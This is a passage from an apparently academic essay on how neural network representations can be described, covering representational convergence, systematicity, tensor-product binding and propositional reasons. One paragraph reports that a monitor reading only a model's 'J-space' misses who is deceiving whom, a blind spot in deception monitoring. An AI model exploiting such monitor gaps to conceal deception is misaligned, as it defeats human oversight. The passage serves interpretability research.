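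In the original two-unit network, twelve descriptions tie if we allow only those with two yes-or-no variables, each of which we can read from the hidden layer with a linear function plus a constant. Six properties qualify as variables: OR, AND, XOR and their negations. We can pair any two except a property and its own negation. For each pair, the output follows a linear rule, and all 16 swaps of either variable match.

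We can shorten the list by requiring both variables to affect the output. That removes the eight pairs that include XOR or its negation, because XOR alone already determines the output. The remaining four pairs all consist of OR and AND, with or without a "not". This result depends largely on allowing only yes-or-no variables, so a realist can't use it to show that OR and AND are the one correct description. If we drop that restriction, the pair made up of the count of ones and AND also qualifies, since both affect the output.

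Joshi and colleagues use "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that we can't tell apart with the evidence we have. Sparse autoencoders leave such ties open because, without further assumptions, it is mathematically impossible to recover the variables behind a set of data from the data alone.

The right data can help, though. One modified autoencoder, trained on pairs of examples that differ in various concepts, provably recovers those concepts, except for their order and scale. But it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs.

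Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and we find the difference only by using a magnet. A realist can accept this, since one filing was magnetised all along. But for the two-unit network, no such test remains. We already know every weight and every state, and the remaining descriptions are translations of each other.

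### Do separate networks end up alike?

The realist also predicted that separately trained networks would develop the same units. In 2024, Huh and colleagues argued for a similar claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, they tested whether inputs with similar activations in one model also had similar activations in another. The match improved as models became larger and better, even between models with different designs and between text and image models. Huh and colleagues suggested that the models were all approaching the structure of a single underlying reality.

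Other studies have found matches too. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe an experiment by Schnaus and colleagues, who tried to pair a vision model's categories with a language model's using only the pattern of similarities within each model, with no examples of correct pairs. With ten categories they could check every possible pairing, and the best one was right up to 100% of the time. A faster method correctly classified 51.1% of the pictures in a standard set, compared with 10% for guessing.

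Some of the evidence is much weaker. When He and colleagues compared brain recordings of people listening to stories with the language model ELMo, the average correlation between the two patterns of similarity was about 0.086.

Learning the same task isn't enough to make networks alike. Here is another network that computes XOR, also with two hidden units:

g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

g2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

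y = g1 + g2

| x1 | x2 | State of the original network (h1, h2) | State of the second network (g1, g2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |

The original network puts (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the same state and keeps (0, 0) and (1, 1) furthest apart. The second puts (0, 0) and (1, 1) in the same state and keeps the other two furthest apart, so no map can read OR or AND from its hidden layer, though we can read both from the original's. This shows that any convergence must come from something more than shared behaviour on a task. It isn't a counterexample to Huh and colleagues' claim, which is about large models with broad training.

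Scale may produce some of the apparent convergence. In a re-analysis also described in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations. When they corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, but some modest, local similarities remained. Gröger's group proposes an "Aristotelian" view in which models share structures relevant to particular tasks.

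If models do converge, we still have to explain why. Ramidi and Scharp accept the shared structure but reject the Platonic conclusion. They mention several more ordinary sources, such as the algorithms that produce the activations, the way human brains process information, and conditions on Earth. All the data came from people living on Earth, and models may agree because they learned from this common source.

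Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren object in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that alignment between models can't settle what a state represents. Two models might match perfectly in which pictures they treat as alike, yet the state they share could still mean either "dog" or "dog or horse in fog". To decide which, we would have to find out how each model uses the state and what counts as success. They think the evidence supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

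A further gap, which matters more for choosing between descriptions, is that comparing patterns of similarity can't identify a model's axes, because rotating its activations leaves the distances between them unchanged. Ramidi and Scharp note that if researchers train the same system twice on the same data, the vector for "cat" will point in a different direction each time, and only its relations to the other vectors will stay the same. So even if two models matched perfectly, we still wouldn't know which directions, if any, were their basic units. Convergence would be evidence for a shared structure, but a relativist can accept that structure and still deny that there is only one correct way to describe it.

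### What could break a tie

Researchers usually prefer the simplest map, but which map is simplest depends on how we measure simplicity. In the two-unit network, the count and AND have the simplest map because each is a single unit, but the sparsest dictionary uses XOR and AND. In large networks, the preference for linear maps has better support, because linear maps became more successful as the language model learned its task. The carry in Llama shows that this preference isn't enough.

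We could also require interventions to leave the network in states that it visits on its own. This would block the theorem, because the states that ordinary runs produce are already in use, so its proof has to send every mixture to a state that no ordinary run produces. But a strict version of the rule would also exclude every description of the two-unit network we have considered, since each permits at least one combination of values that never occurs. The rule works better as a matter of degree. For example, setting OR to 0 while XOR stays at 1 would require both hidden units to be −1, which ReLU never outputs, and this is a good reason not to describe the network in terms of those two variables. Parasites can still pass this test, because the altered state may be one that the model visits for other inputs.

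New inputs are a better test, as long as they differ in kind from the old ones. The flexible maps for the names task did well on new sentences with familiar names and badly on unfamiliar names. New inputs can also correct our labels. Suppose we give fractions to the two-unit network, which was trained only on 0s and 1s. For the input (½, ½), h1 is 1, so it adds up the inputs rather than counting ones. For (1, ½), h2 is ½, so it measures how far the sum exceeds 1, which equals AND when both inputs are 0 or 1. The supposed OR signal, h1 − h2, is the sum capped at 1.

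With these corrections, both vocabularies predict the network's output for every pair of fractions between 0 and 1. Each translates exactly into the other, so no further input of this kind could separate them. The relativist seems to be right about such cases, but the realist is right about the much more common cases where a description that had passed every earlier test fails a new one.

Stability across training runs is the hardest criterion to apply. If we kept only what the two XOR networks have in common, we would lose OR, AND and the sum, leaving only XOR, which we already knew about from the output. A scientist who wants to know how networks in general solve a problem has good reason to ignore whatever varies from run to run, but an auditor checking one model for deception doesn't, because people will use that model, and it may deceive them by a mechanism that no other training run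 would have produced.

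## Limits of frameworks built on explicit syntax

All the descriptions we have compared belong to languages with explicit rules. For example, "OR minus AND" is an arithmetic expression, and its value follows from the rules of arithmetic. But the two-unit network has only weights and activations. This casts some doubt on applying Carnap's approach to networks, since he first developed it for systems of symbols.

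### Formation and transformation rules

In *The Logical Syntax of Language*, Carnap specified a language by two sets of rules. Formation rules determine which strings of symbols are sentences, and transformation rules determine which sentences follow from which. A tiny language for describing the inputs of the two-unit network might have these:

| Formation rules | Transformation rules |
|---|---|
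| "x1" and "x2" are sentences | From "(S and T)", derive S, or derive T |
| If S is a sentence, so is "not S" | From S and T together, derive "(S and T)" |
| If S and T are sentences, so is "(S and T)" | From "not not S", derive S |

Under these rules, "(x1 and not x2)" is a sentence and "x1 not and" isn't, and we can derive "x1" from "(x1 and not x2)". Sentences contradict each other if we can derive from them both a sentence and the same sentence with "not" in front. None of this requires knowing what "x1" means, so people who disagree about what numbers are can still check the same proof.

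Nobody has given a trained network such rules. A language model has a list of tokens, but these are only its inputs and outputs, and everything in between is numbers. Hidden states don't work well as the network's sentences, because nothing makes some of them well formed and others not. Ordinary inputs put the two-unit network only in the states (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), but if we force it into (1, 1), it computes an output as it would from any other state. The weights lead from (2, 1) to the output 0, but they differ from transformation rules because the network can't break them the way a reasoner can break a rule of inference. If damage leaves h2 stuck at 0, the damaged network still does exactly what its weights determine.

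A Carnapian can reply that only the language of the description needs syntax. Physicists describe a gas with equations even though the gas itself has no syntax. Arroyo and da Silva explain that Carnap came to prefer building scientific languages from the top down. Scientists begin with a few abstract terms and general laws, then connect these through a chain of definitions to elementary terms that apply to observations. Causal abstraction works in much the same way, since researchers write down the algorithm before they look for an alignment map.

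That reply is good enough for "the hidden layer represents OR". It is less convincing for "the user plans to deceive the model", which has the same components as "the model plans to deceive the user". Word order distinguishes the two sentences. If a model distinguishes their contents too, something inside it must indicate who plans to deceive whom, as syntax does in a sentence.

### The systematicity argument

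Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that only a system of symbols could explain this ability. If thoughts have parts, as sentences do, we should expect it, because the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. A network might learn one thought without the other, since nothing about networks in general makes the two abilities go together. Fodor and Pylyshyn also required the parts to be present whenever the whole is, so someone who thinks that John loves Mary must have a symbol for John in mind at that moment.

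Their argument also covers reasoning. "Turtles are slower than rabbits" and "Rabbits are slower than Ferraris" together imply that turtles are slower than Ferraris. Lovering and Pavlick (2022) explain in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this inference works only if "rabbits" is the same symbol in both premises, not merely a similar one. This condition is hard for a language model to meet, because its activations for a word vary with the words around it.

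Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a system of symbols, as a computer's circuits do. In that case the symbols would explain the thinking and the network would be the hardware. Lovering and Pavlick point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't explain how to tell whether a network implements such a system.

### Parts that can be recovered

In 1990, the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that a whole can have parts without literally containing them, as long as one reliable procedure builds the whole from the parts and another recovers them. For example, we can number John 1, "loves" 2 and Mary 3, then use the numbers, in word order, as the exponents of 2, 3 and 5. "John loves Mary" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2,250, and "Mary loves John" becomes 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360. We can recover the words and their order by factoring the number, although no piece of the numeral "2,250" stands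 for John.

Paul Smolensky's tensor products do something similar with vectors. Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1). If a network simply added them, it would get (4, 3) whoever loved whom. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, make the same point about number sequences, since a plain sum can't distinguish 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. Smolensky also gives each position, or role, a vector. Suppose the lover's role is (1, 1) and the beloved's is (1, −1). To bind a person to a role, we multiply each number in the person's vector by each number in the role's:

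| | John as lover | Mary as beloved | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | (1, 1) | (3, −3) | (4, −2) |
| Second row | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | (3, 1) |

For "Mary loves John", the sum has the rows (4, 2) and (3, −1). The first column is (4, 3) for both sentences, the same as the plain sum. The second column changes sign between them, so we can use it to tell who loves whom.

To find the lover, we multiply each row by (½, ½) and add. "John loves Mary" gives 4 × ½ − 2 × ½ = 1 and 3 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 2, which is John's vector. Multiplying by (½, −½) instead gives (3, 1), which is Mary's. This step, called unbinding, is linear, so a linear probe can do it. Zhang and McCoy suggest this is why linear probes work on language models. The probes they built from a tensor-product formula did about as well as probes trained in the usual way.

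Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts of a tensor product aren't actually present in the network. All four numbers in the sum depend on both John and Mary, and only those numbers can have effects. So even if an observer can recover John's vector from the sum, that vector can't explain what the network does.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* tests this objection on GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI, by changing one part of a representation and leaving the others alone. The researchers first replaced the model's internal states for its input with states computed from a tensor-product formula. This lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points on arithmetic, logic, code and grammar tasks. They then edited single parts of these states. For example, given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for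 "polite" describing the tourists and added the vector for "polite" describing the economists. The model then behaved as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the expected answer 90.3% of the time on average.

This seems to answer Fodor and McLaughlin, at least for these tasks. Subtracting "polite, describing the tourists" from the state has the effect that removing a symbol would have, even though it isn't a separate piece of the state. The formula also worked for some combinations of word and position that weren't used to fit it, so it wasn't just a list of memorised pairs.

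The researchers supplied the list of roles, so a successful fit doesn't show which roles the network itself uses, as they acknowledge. For example, a scheme that records each item's place from both ends of a list will also fit a network that only counts from the left. The choice of scheme still matters, because some schemes fail. A scheme that ignores order fitted networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter, but not networks trained to copy or reverse a list.

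The researchers think networks approximate symbol systems, a position between the view that networks don't need symbols and the view that they implement symbols exactly. In one experiment, a decoder reconstructed sentences from GPT-OSS's state at the final full stop. It got 71% of the sentences exactly right from the real states and 96% from the formula's versions of them, which suggests that the real states contain a noisy version of the structure. This fits the researchers' view, but the decoder was a separate network, so its higher accuracy on cleaner input doesn't prove that GPT-OSS processes its own states in the same way.

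### Unit tests for concepts

Lovering and Pavlick turned Fodor's theory into tests, like those programmers write for software, that any system of symbolic concepts should pass. They made pictures of 18 kinds of object with invented names. A "dax", for example, combined an oval shape, a horizontal layout and a clean edge. They tested five image networks, using linear probes to name the objects and detect the component concepts.

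| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| The name should depend on the features that define the object | About 98% correct |
| One detector should recognise "vertical" in unfamiliar combinations | About 75% after the least varied training, higher after more varied training |
| Removing the layout should leave shape and edge readable | Mostly successful |
| Removing the layout should stop the system from using it to name the object | All five networks failed |

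The last result is the most important for Fodor, because he held that concepts are causes. After the experimenters removed the layout, a probe could no longer find it, but the system still correctly named objects with different layouts far more often than chance, so the part the probe had read was evidently not the only part that affected the naming.

There are two plausible explanations. First, the erasure may have been imprecise. Lovering and Pavlick erased concepts by iterative null space projection, which can remove too little or too much, and their main results used only its first deletion. Further deletions damaged every concept, including those meant to survive. Second, the networks may represent a combination such as "oval and horizontal" separately, and that representation would survive the removal of "horizontal". Lovering and Pavlick do not determine which explanation is correct.

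These tests also don't address the hardest part of the systematicity argument, because "oval and horizontal" means the same as "horizontal and oval". The edits to GPT-OSS are better evidence on that point because they changed what a word described without changing the word.

### Keeping track of who did what

Recent work has examined variable binding, the connecting of each attribute to the right entity, more closely. Suppose a model reads that box A contains an apple, box B a banana and box C cherries, and must give the colour of the fruit in box B. According to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers have commonly found that models solve this by using the order of the items. The model represents box B as the second box, whatever its name, and looks up the second fruit.

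Binding by position resembles the use of a variable in algebra, but *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten binding tasks and found that position is reliable only near the beginning and end of a text. In the middle, models also use what the paper calls lexical and reflexive mechanisms, which find an item through the word it goes with or through a direct pointer to the item. A symbol system would need only one of these three methods.

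In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) asked when networks learn variables. They trained small models on patterns of arbitrary tokens. For example, after "dog cat cat", which has the pattern ABB, the model should complete "sun hat" with "hat". After "dog cat dog", which has the pattern ABA, it should answer "sun". To test for a variable, they subtracted the average state for one pattern from the model's state at the example's third token and added the average for the other. The flip rate is how often the model then gave the other pattern's answer.

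The flip rate depended on the training data. It rose from near zero with 200 examples to 100% with 100,000. When every token appeared only as A or only as B during training, models did almost perfectly on similar tests, but the flip rate was again near zero. With a small vocabulary, models trained this way also failed when the test reversed the tokens' roles. The network's design mattered much less. The flip rate stayed at 90% or more after Li and Webb removed transformer features that seemed suited to symbols, and simpler networks showed the same signs.

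Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that a network can do well on familiar cases without the general ability. But a network can acquire that ability without built-in symbols if its training data make shortcuts useless.

Binding also affects safety monitoring. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the J-space, the part of a model's state that the Jacobian lens can put into words, encodes who did what to whom. The test sentences described events such as a doctor treating someone. In three open models, linear probes could read the roles almost perfectly from the full state. From the J-space they did little better than chance, and worse than from a random subspace of the same size. A monitor that reads only the J-space could therefore detect "model", "user" and "deceive" but not who is deceiving whom, even if the full state contains that information.

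### Where would the symbols begin?

If networks have something like symbols, we might hope to find the point where a network starts computing with them. Suppose we split a network into an ontology O and a reasoner R, as described earlier, and also require R to match some process of symbolic reasoning, such as a Bayesian network, which connects named variables by probabilities. R would then have the syntax that the network as a whole seems to lack.

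We could accept any two functions O and R that together give F, or we could insist that the split occur at a particular layer. Even the stricter version allows three splits in the two-unit network:

| Where we split | What O provides | What R does |
|---|---|---|
| Before the hidden layer | x1 and x2 | Checks whether exactly one is 1 |
| After the hidden layer | OR and AND | Checks for "OR and not AND" |
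| After the output | XOR | Copies it |

Each R follows a rule of logic, so our requirement doesn't rule any of them out. It is too weak here because any function of a few yes-or-no variables can be written as a truth table. In a large network it would exclude more, unless we also let R be anything we can relabel as symbolic reasoning. Then we would have the same problem as with unrestricted alignment maps.

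An image network may also have no point where sorting ends and reasoning begins. It might filter and combine features in the same way from its first layer to its last, with abstract categories appearing at many depths.

Li and Webb's transformers come closest to having a split. Attention heads in an early layer detect whether the pattern is ABA or ABB, and later layers apply it by gradually rotating the state until the right token is in the position that the output reads. This doesn't look much like deriving one sentence from another. In GPT-OSS, structure is also spread across the states of different words. When the researchers changed which word appeared, editing only that word's own states usually worked almost as well as editing other words' states too, but changing its position in the sentence often failed without those additional edits. It seems safer to look for a split in one task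 at a time than to assume that a model has a single ontology.

### Propositions as sets of inputs

A framework could also do without sentences. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, identify a proposition with the set of situations in which it is true. For the two-unit network, the situations are the four possible input pairs, and the proposition that exactly one input is 1 is the set {(0, 1), (1, 0)}. The method is a step towards the propositional interpretability that Chalmers called for.

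They treat a neuron as a reason for or against propositions. Its reasons vector lists its activation in each situation. Let b(k) be the probability of situation k before we consider the neuron, and x_k the neuron's activation there. The neuron changes the probability of a proposition A to

b′(A) = Σ_{k in A} e^(x_k) b(k) / Σ_{all k} e^(x_k) b(k),

so situations in which the neuron is more active become more probable. The neuron's strength as a reason for A is

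½ log(new odds of A / old odds of A),

with natural logarithms. It is positive if the neuron makes A more probable and negative if it makes A less probable.

The output of the two-unit network has the vector (0, 1, 1, 0). All four inputs start with a probability of ¼, so the old odds of XOR are 1. The new odds are (e + e)/(1 + 1) = e, which gives a strength of ½ log e = 0.5. The other strengths follow in the same way:

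| Unit or group | Reasons vector | OR | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | (0, 1, 1, 2) | 0.73 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| h2 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.23 | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| h1 and h2 together | (0, 1, 1, 3) | 1.07 | 1.12 | −0.68 |
| Output | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.50 |

One neuron can support several propositions to different degrees, so the method doesn't require a single label for h1. Hornischer and Leitgeb also offer a simpler reading, in which a neuron represents the set of inputs that make it positive. This gives OR for h1, AND for h2 and XOR for the output.

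The third row shows a weakness in how Hornischer and Leitgeb interpret a group of neurons. They add the neurons' vectors, which makes the hidden layer a reason against XOR even though the layer determines XOR completely. The output unit instead subtracts twice h2 from h1, which turns the same activations into a reason for XOR. So what a group of neurons supports depends on how later layers combine their activations.

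In a test on LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the method took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against the correct digit and pushed their activations in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, the network always changed its answer. Attempts to make it choose a particular wrong digit succeeded about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits. In a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, changing ten of the 896 numbers in the last layer reversed 97.9% of its correct "positive" verdicts on film reviews and 98.6% of its correct "negative" ones.

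These results show that the method finds neurons that affect the answer. But the experimenters often pushed activations to several times their usual values, so we can't conclude that the neurons play the same role in ordinary runs. They also chose the situations and propositions in advance, so they still needed a vocabulary, though not one made of sentences.

### More than one format

Looking for a single language in a network may be a mistake. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, the philosopher Mallory argues that one model may have several kinds of vehicle in several formats. Some representations are only labels, like the numbers that some methods assign to tokens in no meaningful order. Others have an analogue format, in which the arrangement of states mirrors an arrangement in the world. Mallory counts these as structural representations only if the network computes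 with the relations between those states.

Whether a network can use the relation between two states depends on its design. An attention head can, because it multiplies vectors from different parts of the text. Mallory contrasts this with recurrent networks, which compress the preceding text into one state and have no operation for comparing words in this way. Mallory also distinguishes contents stored in the weights, which stay the same across texts, from contents in the activations, which vary with the text.

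The evidence fits the idea that networks use several kinds of code better than the idea that they use only one. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to represent its character count as a position on a curve, while GPT-OSS binds words to positions in something like a tensor product. A framework with a syntax of roles and fillers would suit the binding in GPT-OSS but would be little help in understanding the curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

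### Inference, negation and contradiction

Sets of inputs can replace some of what syntax provides. "Not A" is the set of inputs outside A, "A and B" is the set of inputs in both, and A follows from B if every input in B is also in A. A and B contradict each other if they share no inputs.

But these relations hold between the sets, and the reasons a neuron provides don't have to follow them. The output of the two-unit network is a reason for "the input is (0, 1)" and for "the input is (1, 0)", each with a strength of 0.27. These can't both be true, but there is no contradiction in supporting both, because evidence often favours several rival possibilities at once. The output is also a reason *against* "the input is not (1, 0)", with a strength of −0.27, even though that sentence follows from "the input is (0, 1)". Accepting a sentence commits someone to whatever the transformation rules derive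 from it, but having a reason for the sentence does not.

Negation has a different problem. The method defines a neuron's strength for "not A" as the opposite of its strength for A, so it can never find a neuron that supports both. It therefore cannot detect a model that fails Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard for beliefs. To check for this, we have to give the model a sentence and its negation and compare the results, and we know that one negates the other only from the syntax of English.

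Sets also can't distinguish propositions that are true in exactly the same situations. "101 is prime" and "2 + 2 = 4" are true in every situation, so they are the same set. The method assigns them no strength because their probability can't change, so it is a poor tool for studying how a model works through a proof.

Explicit rules also give us a standard of correct reasoning. GPT-OSS correctly answered 76% of a set of syllogism problems, such as working out what follows from "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters". A transformation rule gives the right conclusion whatever nouns we put in, so we can use it to identify the other 24% of answers as mistakes. The rule may exist only in our language, and we can still use it to judge the answers of a model that follows it only approximately or not at all.
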